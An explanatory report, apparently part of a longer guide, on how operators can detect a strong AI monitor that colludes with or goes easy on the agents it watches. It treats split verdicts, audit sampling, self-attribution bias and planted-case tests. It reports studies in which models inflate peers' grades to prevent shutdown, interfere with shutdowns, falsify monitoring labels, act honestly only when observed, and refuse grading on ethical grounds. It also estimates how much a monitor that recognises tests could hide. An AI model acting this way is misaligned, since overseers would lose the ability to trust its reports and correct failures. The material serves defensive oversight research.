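The weak monitor catches 50% of harmful actions and the strong monitor misses 10%, so 5% of harmful actions get a weak-only flag. The weak monitor raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless actions and the strong monitor correctly passes 99%, so 1.98% of harmless actions get one. Harmful actions are therefore about 2.5 times as likely as harmless ones to get a weak-only flag (a likelihood ratio of 5 ÷ 1.98). Since 0.01% of all actions are harmful, a weak-only flag raises the chance that an action is harmful from 0.01% to roughly 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

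If the strong monitor clears every harmful action, each one that the weak monitor catches becomes a weak-only flag. Half of all harmful actions then produce this result, the ratio rises to about 25, and the chance that an action flagged this way is harmful is about 0.25%, or one in 400.

An honest strong monitor's clearance lowers the chance of harm tenfold. A colluding monitor's clearance adds essentially no information, so the chance stays about the same as after the weak monitor's flag alone. The operator doesn't know which kind of monitor gave the clearance, but the flagged action is almost certainly harmless in both cases.

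A strong-only flag is better evidence of harm than a weak-only flag, provided that the strong monitor is honest. It occurs for 45% of harmful actions and 0.98% of harmless ones, so it is about 46 times as likely when an action is harmful, and an action flagged this way has a 0.46% chance of being harmful. Auditors who want to find as much harm as possible should therefore read strong-only flags before weak-only ones. To test the strong monitor, they need the cases that the weak one flagged, since harm that both monitors cleared won't be among the flags.

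A split is even weaker evidence of collusion than it is of harm. The weak monitor is only about 1.002 times as likely to be alone in flagging an action when the strong monitor is colluding as when it is honest, so an operator who put the chance of collusion at 0.1% should leave it there. If an audit then confirms that the action was harmful, the split becomes 10 times as likely under collusion, because an honest strong monitor clears a tenth of harmful actions and a colluding one clears all of them. The operator's estimate should then rise to about 1%. A second confirmed case would raise it to about 9%, but only if the two misses were independent. Ten near-identical invoice edits that the strong monitor cleared should therefore count as little more than one miss.

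### Why counting splits does not expose collusion

The table shows whether an operator could watch for a rise in the number of splits instead of running audits. It compares an ordinary month with one in which the strong monitor clears all 100 harmful actions and otherwise behaves normally. The last column gives each count's standard deviation, which measures how much the count would vary from month to month by chance.

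| Verdicts | Honest strong monitor | Strong monitor clears all harm | Typical random variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 245 | 200 | 16 |
| Only the weak monitor flags | 19,803 | 19,848 | 139 |
| Only the strong monitor flags | 9,844 | 9,799 | 99 |
| Neither flags | 970,108 | 970,153 | 170 |

Weak-only flags rise by 45, about a third of their typical random variation. If nothing else changed, the accumulated excess would take about 38 months to reach two standard deviations. In practice other things always change, and a rise in the weak monitor's false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.005% would alone add about 50 weak-only flags.

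The number of joint flags is more informative, since it falls by nearly three standard deviations. But a month in which the agents did no harm would also produce 200 joint flags. The drop is a reason for the operator to look more closely, but the operator can't tell from the count alone whether oversight is failing.

### Comparing the monitors on confirmed harm

The difference becomes obvious when the operator looks only at the 50 actions in the example that the weak monitor flagged and a person confirmed as harmful. An honest strong monitor would also have flagged 45 of them, and one that clears every harmful action would have flagged none.

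An honest strong monitor may flag more than 45, because the harm a weak monitor catches is likely to be the easier kind. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, an honest strong monitor would flag 48 of the 50 cases that the weak one catches. The comparison uses no verdicts on other cases, so it also works when the strong monitor reads only what the weak one passes on.

The problem is how long it takes to find the 50 cases. The weak monitor flagged 20,048 actions, so an auditor has to read about 400 flags to find one harmful action. At ten minutes per flag, that is 67 hours for each confirmed case. Reading all the flags would take about 3,300 hours, or a month's work for 21 people.

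It is much quicker to begin with the actions that both monitors flagged. An auditor can read all 245 in about 41 hours and, if the strong monitor is honest, should find about 45 harmful ones. Even one shows that the strong monitor doesn't clear every harmful action. If there are none, either the agents did no harm that the weak monitor could catch or the strong monitor cleared it, and the auditor has to read a random sample of the actions that only the weak monitor flagged. If 50 of all those actions were harmful, a sample of 1,200, which would take about 200 hours to read, would contain about three on average and none only about 5% of the time.

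If the operator finds no confirmed cases, there may have been no sabotage, or too little for the sample to catch reliably. If the agents took 20 harmful actions in the month and the weak monitor flagged ten, a sample of 1,200 would miss all ten more than half the time. Without confirmed cases, the operator learns nothing about how the strong monitor treats real harm and has to rely on planted cases, which the strong monitor may recognise as tests.

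How the operator selects cases also matters. If the operator audits only weak-only flags, the strong monitor will have cleared every harmful action in the sample, because the sample includes only actions it cleared. Even an honest strong monitor clears five harmful actions a month that the weak one flags. The comparison is fair only if joint flags were as likely to be selected as weak-only flags, or if the operator corrects for the difference.

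If the strong monitor caught none of the 50 confirmed cases, that would show that it fails on real harm, but not why. If it also misses similar planted cases, it probably has a blind spot. If it catches 90% of planted cases and none of the real ones, the innocent explanation is that the planted cases were easier or of a different kind. An engineer can test that by planting copies of the confirmed cases with only the names and file paths changed. If the monitor catches the copies after clearing the originals, collusion becomes a serious possibility. Sorting the confirmed cases by type of harm would also help, since a good overall catch rate can hide one type that the strong monitor nearly always clears.

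### Honest divergence in weak-to-strong training

Researchers have studied honest disagreement between weak and strong models most closely in training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small models to train large ones as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes.

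The large model nearly always ended up better than its supervisor, though it could have learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieved when trained on correct answers. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

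Burns and colleagues also measured how often the large model, or student, gave the same answer as its supervisor. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. Training rewarded agreement with the supervisor's labels, so it gave the students no incentive to disagree. This is good evidence that a strong model can disagree with a weak one honestly, and mostly where the weak one is mistaken.

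The effect was far from complete. Students' agreement with their supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they had copied some of its errors. When the capability gap was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers also warned that future models may copy human errors more readily, because they will be very good at predicting what people think.

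Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave a mathematical reason for the link between disagreement and improvement. They considered models that predict numbers, and measured error and disagreement as average squared differences. Under their assumptions:

strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − disagreement between the two models

If the weak model's error is 10 and the two models' disagreement is 4, the strong model's error is at most 6. The proof treats training as finding the function closest to the weak labels among all those the strong model can learn. That set must contain the true function and be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. The lines from the strong model's answer to the weak labels and to the truth then meet at a right angle or wider, and the bound follows from Pythagoras'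 theorem. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with an additional error term in the more realistic case.

The inequality assumes that training brings the strong model as close to the weak labels as it can get. Nobody trains a strong monitor to match a weak one in this way, so the inequality doesn't show that every departure from the weak monitor is an improvement. A strong monitor could also depart from the weak one because it clears harm on purpose. The assumptions are hard to meet even in training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that analyses of this type usually ignore the statistical dependence between the two models, which exists because one learned from the other.

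Later work also shows why disagreement can't replace correct answers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied several weak supervisors and a student with a simple linear learning rule. The supervisors' disagreements reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they share. If the truth were different but the supervisors' answers stayed the same, every error would change by the same amount and the disagreements would not change. Li and Cai built two situations with identical unlabelled data, one where the student improves on a given supervisor and one where it does worse. No method that uses only the unlabelled data can beat a coin toss in both at telling whether the student improves. A limited number of correct labels can provide the missing information, and for monitors those labels come from human audits.

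More recent training methods have had mixed success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents search for better ones. With small open-weight models, the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, while two human researchers had recovered at most 0.23 in a week. But when the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was within the noise. Another of the agents' methods compared the weak labels with a signal from inside the strong model and gave little weight to examples where the two disagreed, since at least one had to be wrong. That is reasonable when there are plenty of other examples to learn from, but an operator who set aside disagreements between monitors in the same way would discard the cases most likely to expose a lenient one.

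Divergence isn't always benign. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Super(ficial)-alignment* that when training goals conflicted, strong models made some of their errors in areas where they had knowledge that their weak supervisors lacked. Such errors became more common as the capability gap widened. The models were small by current standards, and the pattern doesn't establish that the errors were intentional.

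### What happens as the gap widens

If the results from training carry over to monitoring, honest monitors should disagree more as the strong one improves and the weak one stays the same. Suppose the shop's new strong monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, down from 1%. It now clears more of the weak monitor's false alarms, which adds about 180 weak-only flags a month. That is four times the increase that collusion caused in the earlier comparison, and it comes entirely from the strong monitor's lower false-alarm rate.

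Suppose also that the shop's agents become more capable and their harmful edits become subtler, so that the weak monitor catches only 10% of them and the strong one still catches 90%. Two honest monitors would then disagree on 82 of the 100 harmful actions, up from 50. In 81 of those disagreements, only the strong monitor would flag the action.

Comparing the monitors on confirmed harm also gets harder. The weak monitor now flags ten harmful actions a month among roughly 20,000 false alarms, so each confirmed case takes about 2,000 audits, or more than 330 hours. An honest strong monitor would flag nine of the ten and a colluding one would flag none, which is still a clear difference if the operator can spare the hours to find the ten cases. A better weak monitor would reduce the auditing time but would be harder to trust. The ten cases also test the strong monitor only on harm that the weak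 one can still detect, so the operator depends on the strong monitor alone for the other 90 harmful actions.

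## Testing whether a monitor goes easy on other AI systems

An operator who relies on a strong monitor to catch most of the harm needs to know whether it holds AI agents to the same standard as humans. The operator can test this by showing the monitor the same action twice, changing only who appears to have taken it or what consequences the actor will face. If the verdicts shift consistently in one direction across such pairs, the monitor is biased.

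The question put to the monitor must have the same correct answer whoever acted. For example, the operator can ask whether an edit lets customers open each other's invoices. Asking whether the edit was authorised would invalidate the test, because the shop may allow its AI agents, but not its contractors, to change access checks.

Suppose the shop plants 200 harmful edits and shows the monitor each one in two separate conversations, once as an AI agent's work and once as a human contractor's.

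| | Flags the agent's version | Clears the agent's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags the contractor's version | 170 | 16 |
| Clears the contractor's version | 4 | 10 |

The monitor catches 93% of the edits when they seem to come from a contractor and 87% when they seem to come from an agent, so the number of missed edits nearly doubles, from 14 to 26. The evidence of bias comes from the 20 edits on which the verdict changed. The monitor caught 16 of them only when they seemed to come from a contractor and 4 only when they seemed to come from an agent. If those changes were only noise, they should go each way about equally often, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

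The operator should run harmless edits through the same test. If the monitor also flags more of them when they carry the contractor's name, it may simply be stricter with people. If it flags harmless edits at the same rate under either name, it is overlooking harm from agents in particular.

Several kinds of leniency are possible, and each needs its own swap.

| What the operator changes | What a change in the verdict would reveal |
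| --- | --- |
| The named author, from a human to an AI agent | Favour towards AI systems in general |
| The named author, from another developer's model to a copy of the monitor | Favour towards the monitor's own kind |
| The place of the action in the conversation, from text the user supplies to the model's own earlier reply | Favour towards what the model has just done |
| The consequence of a bad verdict, from a routine correction to permanent shutdown | Protection of whoever would suffer |

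### When the monitor judges its own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that are the same model as the agent they review. Coding agents already review their own changes before a developer accepts them. Asking for the review as a follow-up question in the same conversation takes the least computation, because the model can reuse what it has already computed on the text.

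The researchers compared three formats. In the fresh format, a user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the follow-up format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks about it. In the combined format, the model acts and rates the action in a single reply.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Some tasks involved fixing real software problems, and automated tests showed which fixes worked. In other tasks, instructions planted in the files pushed the model to write insecure code, and the researchers kept only the cases where it did. They also used simulated office work in which an agent could send confidential documents to outsiders.

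On the software fixes, the monitor rated a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time in the fresh format, 92% in the follow-up format and 89% in the combined one. It therefore ranked pairs wrongly eight to eleven times as often in the latter two formats. Most of the increase in ratings was for broken fixes. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the operator could have corrected for it by moving the cut-off, but that doesn't correct pairs the monitor ranks in the wrong order.

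The effect was larger in some other settings. In one, a monitor became five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the fresh format, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer, so ordinary inconsistency doesn't explain the difference well.

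To check whether the fresh format simply makes models stricter about everything, Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's work in all the formats. The gap between formats was largest when a model rated its own output, and it often disappeared when the output came from a different model. On multiple-choice questions, models raised their ratings of the option they had picked. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more about insecure code before its verdict didn't consistently reduce the bias.

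Naming the author had little effect. When the researchers showed the same insecure code in a fresh conversation and attributed it to the model itself, another model or nobody in particular, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. An operator who ran the swapped-author test, changing only the label, would probably have concluded that these monitors were impartial, even though they were much more lenient when the action was part of their own conversation. The operator therefore has to test the monitor in the format in which it will work.

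### Why stored transcripts can hide the bias

Operators often measure a monitor on a fixed set of transcripts, because they can reuse it and know the right answers. But the actions in those transcripts usually come from another model or a person. In the software tests, the follow-up and combined formats both scored 99% when the monitor rated another model's code. A developer who relied on that figure would have expected 99% in use but seen about 90%.

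Tests that use prewritten text can even suggest that models judge their own work more harshly. Khullar and colleagues placed prewritten essays so that they seemed to be the model's own. Seven of the ten models became harsher on average, including Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74 points. However, some models underestimated risk in prewritten computer-use scenarios, about half of which involved phishing or scam emails.

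The shop's operator might have the monitor flag anything it rates 6 or higher for risk, a cut-off that worked well on stored transcripts. The model might rate the invoice edit 8 in a fresh conversation but 5 just after writing it, in which case the monitor wouldn't flag the edit and the hole would go live. To detect this in advance, the operator has to let the model produce its own edits, have people determine which are harmful, and then collect the model's ratings of those edits in both formats.

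The operator can easily correct this bias by copying the transcript into a new conversation and asking the monitor to judge it there. AI judges may still show another form of self-favour, giving higher scores to models similar to themselves.

The experiments were limited to short tasks, not assignments in which an agent might take hundreds of steps, and most of the misbehaviour came from setups designed to provoke it. The models are no longer the strongest available, so the effect in current monitors could be larger or smaller. Still, they produced a result that looks like collusion even though they were very unlikely to be scheming. Khullar and colleagues conclude that such failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that they can occur even when scheming has been ruled out.

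### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

Self-rating involves no stated stakes for the agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a truthful verdict would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight models they studied, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, sometimes acted to protect the other model. Their actions included interfering with the shutdown itself, but the most relevant behaviour for monitoring is inflating the other model's evaluation.

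*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes two grading tasks from the original study. In one, a model summarises a year of financial results produced under another agent and grades that agent from A to C by company guidelines. The results show steady losses, so an honest grade is C, which triggers shutdown. In the other, the model scores 20 pieces of the agent's work against a benchmark. The researchers chose work that fails, and the agent is retired if it gets a failing score.

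The grading model also receives a record of how well it and the other agent have worked together, through a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. The record includes a trust score of 9.5 out of ten for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. To measure grade inflation, the researchers subtracted a baseline from each result to avoid counting ordinary generosity or bad arithmetic as protection of the peer.

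Models protected even peers that they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more. The rates reached 99%, which is the maximum across the study's conditions, not a typical rate of inflated grades. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the score when they thought nobody was. A leniency test that looks like a test could therefore falsely reassure the operator.

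The models may have been playing a part. The scenario gives a model a trusted colleague, proof that the colleague is failing and the power to end its existence, and in plenty of fiction a loyal character would protect the colleague. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer. If so, the researchers didn't ask for the behaviour, but a model can take a cue from a file as well as from an instruction. An inflated grade is false even if the model was role-playing. But the possibility of role-playing limits any estimate of how often this happens in ordinary monitoring, where the monitor usually has no history with the agent and isn't told that a bad verdict will end it.

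Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) gives two likely explanations for the behaviour, without claiming that the models feel friendship. Models may have learned human habits of loyalty from their training text, or they may have extended a rule against causing harm to cover deleting another AI system. Under either explanation, the behaviour would be a side effect of training, with no shared plan between the two models.

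Some models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. The original study recorded refusals separately, and operators should do the same. An open refusal still interferes with oversight, but it doesn't mislead anyone. If a monitor refuses to grade 30 of 100 cases, the operator knows which 30 need another reader, but wouldn't know which to recheck if the monitor had passed 30 failing agents instead.

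### The same protection for human colleagues

The replication tested five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. It confirmed that the behaviour exists and that, in most scenarios, models do more for better peers. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original ones. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and the original team also got results different from its published ones when it reran that model with the same setup. The model or the service that provides it had probably changed, so a leniency score for a commercial model may go out of date without notice to the operator.

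The replication's most useful addition was a test in which a human employee, who would lose their job after a low score, replaced the AI peer as author while the relationship history stayed the same. Across four models, the researchers found no significant difference in how much the models protected the AI peer and the employee. A separate AI judge read the grading models' reports to check that the change had registered, and it identified the employee as a person in at least 99.8% of them.

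The experiment could have missed a small difference, but the result counts against the idea that models protect each other out of loyalty to AI systems as a group. It fits better with a general reluctance to ruin a colleague, which models could have learned from human writing or from training that rewards kindness. The operator would still need to correct the monitor's leniency, but in a different way. If the leniency comes from the shared history and the threat, the operator can remove both from what the monitor reads. A monitor can judge the invoice edit without knowing whether the agent has been a pleasant partner or what will happen to it afterwards. To find out which of the two matters, the operator can remove only the threat, then only the shared history.

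In the replication, smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family generally showed more peer-preservation than larger ones, although the decline across the five sizes was uneven. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a post on the blog AnIntent, treats the breadth of the original findings as a sign that the behaviour is inherent in highly capable models, but the replication points the other way for this family. The smallest model initially retrieved the stored history in only about 46% of runs, so it often lacked the information that it had a peer. A reminder raised this to 99%. Any operator who tests a monitor by swapping authors should likewise check that it reads the author's name, because a monitor that never does will seem impartial.

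The effect of longer reasoning again varied by model. In the scenarios about deleting or moving a peer's files, Gemini 3 Flash protected the peer more when it reasoned longer, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protected it less. In nearly all the Kimi K2.5 runs that went wrong, the written reasoning contained both an acknowledgment of a conflict with the model's instructions and a justification. Simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely in those runs, though the AI classifier that sorted the reasoning could have made mistakes. Human auditors can also look for this kind of reasoning, as long as models keep writing it down.

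Training against one visible form of protection may leave the tendency in place. At three stages of training for OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of the four protective behaviours changed little, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But one behaviour fell from 9.1 to 2.8, and another, behaving honestly only when observed, rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A falling rate of inflated grades could likewise mean that the monitor now protects agents in some other way. This evidence comes from only one model, so it justifies little more than broader tests.

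Rundong Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, places this behaviour last in a three-stage framework. A model first protects its own preferences during training, then takes more drastic action when it faces replacement, and finally protects other models. The framework is a way of organising findings and is not evidence that a monitor that inflates a grade will go on to do anything worse.

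*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents four case studies of frontier models acting as agents. In one of them, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, models falsified labels for AI monitoring. If a model labelled the operator's test cases, a lenient monitor could score well because the labels are lenient too. People should therefore decide the correct labels for at least some of the cases in any leniency test.

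### Agents told to supervise a shutdown

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford told AI agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent that system's shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relays a report in the German newspaper Bild. They tried more often when the experiment included more agents and when the shutdown looked more final.

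Some agents gave ethical reasons or claimed a right to self-defence, and one said the shutdown would be like murder if it destroyed data tied to the other system's memory or identity. Others discussed how to avoid setting off warnings. An operator should treat these responses differently, because a monitor that states an ethical objection has told the operator that it won't do the job, while one that plans to stay unnoticed has given up on honest reporting.

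The 38.3% figure is hard to use as a measure of peer leniency because it is a rate, not a difference between conditions. Some of the same agents might have resisted deleting a customer database or closing a colleague's account, since many models learn to avoid destructive and irreversible steps. The effect of making the shutdown more final is as consistent with this caution as with concern for the partner. A suitable control would keep the instructions and the degree of finality the same but replace the AI partner with an ordinary program. The researchers reject the conclusion that the systems are conscious and think the systems reproduce behaviour and arguments from their training data.

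Operators could apply this mainly by separating the job of reporting what an agent did from the job of penalizing it. A monitor that only reports has less reason, real or imitated, to distort its report than one that must also impose the penalty. Separation would also make the records clearer, because a person could see whether the report was false or whether the supervisor reported honestly and then declined to act.

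### Regard for other models' welfare

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured a milder tendency that could explain some of this protection. They call it welfare regard and define it as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another possible subject of welfare, for its own sake. A model that shares its resources with a struggling agent only to help the team finish sooner would not be showing welfare regard.

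The study tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven environments where models work with or on other models. Opus 4.8 generally showed the most regard for other models, followed by Kimi K3. For example, Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subagent (a model working under its direction) that expressed distress and to give models in its experiments a way to leave.

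Two of the results matter for choosing a monitor. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed more regard for models of their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 also did more for another model when that model expressed more distress, when it had more parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and when Opus had to give up less to help. A monitor usually gives up nothing by clearing a case, and a strong monitor often comes from the same family as the agent it watches. If the pattern carries over to verdicts, both conditions would favour leniency.

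A model that is kind to other AI agents may not go easy on them as a monitor. Supporting a distressed subagent deceives nobody, and a model could do this and still report a dangerous edit, as a considerate human auditor would. An operator can test for a connection by giving the monitor the same harmful edit with and without a sentence in which the agent pleads to be spared, then repeating the comparison with agents from the monitor's own model family and from another developer. If the monitor favours its own family, that would be a reason to buy a monitor from another developer, separate from the mixed evidence that models from different developers make different mistakes.

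Cassel and colleagues say they measured only apparent regard. A model that adds protections to an experiment may be concerned about the models in it, or it may be following conventions it has learned about how considerate researchers behave. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI work at Microsoft, a competitor of Anthropic, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that Anthropic in effect trains Claude to think it may be conscious and may deserve moral consideration. He says a system trained this way will act as if it were entitled to protection. Opus 4.8's high regard for other models is consistent with that account. But Kimi K3, from a different developer, came second, and all eight models in the peer-preservation study showed protective behaviour, so one company's training documents can't be the whole explanation.

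Regard for other models, whatever its source, may make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with each other, as Cassel and colleagues warn. They say that the Hugging Face incident showed such cooperation was no longer hypothetical, but that it is unclear whether regard for other models' welfare played any part. They also note that the same disposition may support useful teamwork between agents. An operator who trained all such regard out of a model might lose some of that teamwork and would not necessarily gain an honest monitor.

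### Would differing systems really collude?

All of this evidence concerns the inclinations of individual models. Collusion requires at least two systems whose behaviour fits together, and researchers disagree about how likely that is as systems become more capable.

Eric Drexler argued in his 2022 essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion* that collusion among many differing systems is fragile. Each participant has to recognise the opportunity, want the same outcome and trust the others to keep quiet, and a single system that reports what it sees can expose the rest. Operators can also make collusion harder by giving systems different training and tasks, limiting what they can remember or tell each other, and rewarding accurate reports.

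If monitors decide independently whether to report a harmful agent, adding more of them makes it less likely that they all stay silent. Suppose each monitor has an 80% chance of going along with the agent. Ten monitors would all stay silent about 11% of the time, and 20 monitors about 1% of the time.

But the choices may not be independent. Ten copies of one model, given the same case, may reason the same way and reach the same decision, in which case the chance that all ten stay silent remains 80%. Each copy can work out what it would do in the others' place, much as two friends who lose each other in a station may both go to the main entrance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* argues that sufficiently capable systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, so playing different AIs against each other would stop working. Khullar and colleagues cite a more modest concern,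 that a monitor may keep quiet because it infers that the action came from a copy of itself and that the case isn't a test.

Much of the disagreement is about how similar the systems' aims are. Two systems that already want the same thing may not need great intelligence to collude, because approving a copy's work is about the simplest policy they could settle on without communicating. If their aims differ, intelligence alone gives a monitor no reason to help the other system. The peer-preservation results count somewhat against Drexler's side here, because models from several developers showed the same protective tendency, so using different suppliers might not ensure that the systems have different aims. But the replication suggests that the models protect people too. Reluctance to see a colleague harmed is a much weaker basis for collusion than a shared goal that conflicts with the operator's,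 and it gives a monitor no obvious reason to hide a security hole when nothing bad will happen to the agent.

Another difficulty for Drexler is that exposure works only if someone believes the system that reports. An honest report from the shop's weak monitor could easily go unread among its thousands of false alarms. The report needs to include evidence that an auditor can check quickly, such as the line of code and the invoice that a stranger can now open.

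The two sides also assume different arrangements. Drexler's argument depends on many systems that differ from each other, but a typical operator has only an agent, a strong monitor that may be a copy of the agent, and a weak monitor that misses the subtlest harm. That harm goes unnoticed if the strong monitor fails to report it, and the strong monitor is the one most likely to share any aims the agent has.

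## Checking whether a lack of alarms means a lack of problems

If no monitor raises an alarm, the agents may have done nothing wrong. But the monitors may also share a blind spot, be protecting the agents, or have stopped receiving data on the agents' activity. The alarm record is empty in every case, so the operator needs some idea of what it should have contained.

### How many alarms to expect

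Suppose the shop's monitors normally raise eight alarms a week about access to customers' invoices. If alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, the weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a week with none is e^−8, or about 0.03%. Such a week would happen about once in 57 years, so the operator should assume that something has changed. A week with three alarms or fewer is much weaker evidence of a change, because it happens by chance about 4% of the time.

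A silent week is less surprising if alarms come in clusters, as they do when one confused agent sets off several. If the eight alarms usually come from two incidents with four alarms each, the chance of a silent week is e^−2, or about 14%. The operator should check how much past weeks varied before relying on the 0.03% figure. Watching more monitors also makes it more likely that one will be silent by chance. With 50 monitors that each average eight alarms a week, this will happen about every 14 months.

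Alarms also have to be counted by type. The shop's weak monitor raises about 20,000 flags a month, so losing 35 invoice alarms would not stand out from the normal variation in that total.

Most silent weeks probably have dull causes, which the operator should rule out first:

- **Workload.** The agents may have edited less invoice code than usual. If they made half as many edits, the operator should expect four alarms, and the chance of none rises to about 2%.
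- **Thresholds.** Someone may have raised a monitor's cut-off to spare the reviewers. The record of configuration changes should show this.
- **Software.** An update may have changed the monitor. The operator can run last month's transcripts through the current version, which should flag mostly the same cases. If the agent is the part that changed, it may simply make fewer mistakes.
- **Logging.** The monitors may no longer receive everything the agents do. The operator can compare the number of edits in the logs with the number in the shop's code repository, which keeps its own record.

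If none of these explains the silence, collusion is still not the obvious next explanation. If seven of the eight weekly alarms are usually false, a monitor that colluded by clearing only the harmful edits would still raise seven alarms a week.

### Planted cases and the rule of three

Suppose the operator plants 300 harmful edits over several months, and every edit is flagged by at least one monitor. If 1% of such edits got past every monitor, the monitors would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The operator can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of such edits get past every monitor.

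If an operator plants 300 harmful edits and the monitors catch them all, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3 ÷ n after n cases without a miss, because e^−3 is about 5%. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limit applies only to the kinds of harm that the operator planted, and it is higher for each kind separately because there are fewer cases of each. If the 300 edits are split equally among ten kinds and none is missed, the limit for any one kind is about 10%.

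The rule also explains why the operator can't rely on reading a sample of what the monitors cleared. In the shop's month of a million actions, both monitors clear 970,108, of which five are harmful. An auditor who spends about 50 hours reading 300 of the cleared actions, chosen at random, will almost certainly find no harm. But that result is consistent with a harm rate of up to 1%, or about 9,700 harmful actions.

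Another weakness of planted cases is that a monitor may recognise them as planted. Suppose the strong monitor recognises 240 of the 300 and flags them regardless of what it would do with real harm. Only the other 60 then test its honesty, and the limit rises to 5%. If it recognises all 300, the test rules out a blind spot for this kind of harm but doesn't show that the monitor would report a real case.

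### How well models tell a test from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether they came from a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random transcript from a test as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so the stronger models released since may well score higher still. An earlier study that *EvalDetectBench* builds on reported scores of up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work, the kind of text that monitors read.

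The researchers asked each model directly, using the questions that brought out its best performance, so they treat the scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real-use transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

The scores also depended on which model had written the transcript. In a separate comparison of six models, the choice of writer accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed, and all six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the least test-like. Replacing the last few messages with another model's text didn't remove the effect. An operator who plants edits written by a different model from the shop's agent could therefore accidentally make the edits easier to recognise.

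A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently. Still, test recognition is a serious enough problem that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

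A rough calculation shows how much a dishonest monitor could hide. Suppose it scores 0.89 at telling planted edits from real ones, and clears a harmful edit only when it is nearly certain that the edit is real, so that it wrongly clears one planted edit in 1,000. It would then pass a 300-case test without a miss about three times in four. If the signal it uses to tell the two kinds of edit apart follows a bell curve of the same width for each, it would clear only about 9% of real harmful edits. With a score of 0.95, it would clear about 22%. The bell curves are a guess, and the result depends heavily on their tails. But if the result is roughly right, the 1% limit is far too optimistic for a monitor with this level of recognition. The monitor would still be of little use to an agent, because it would report most of the agent's harmful edits.

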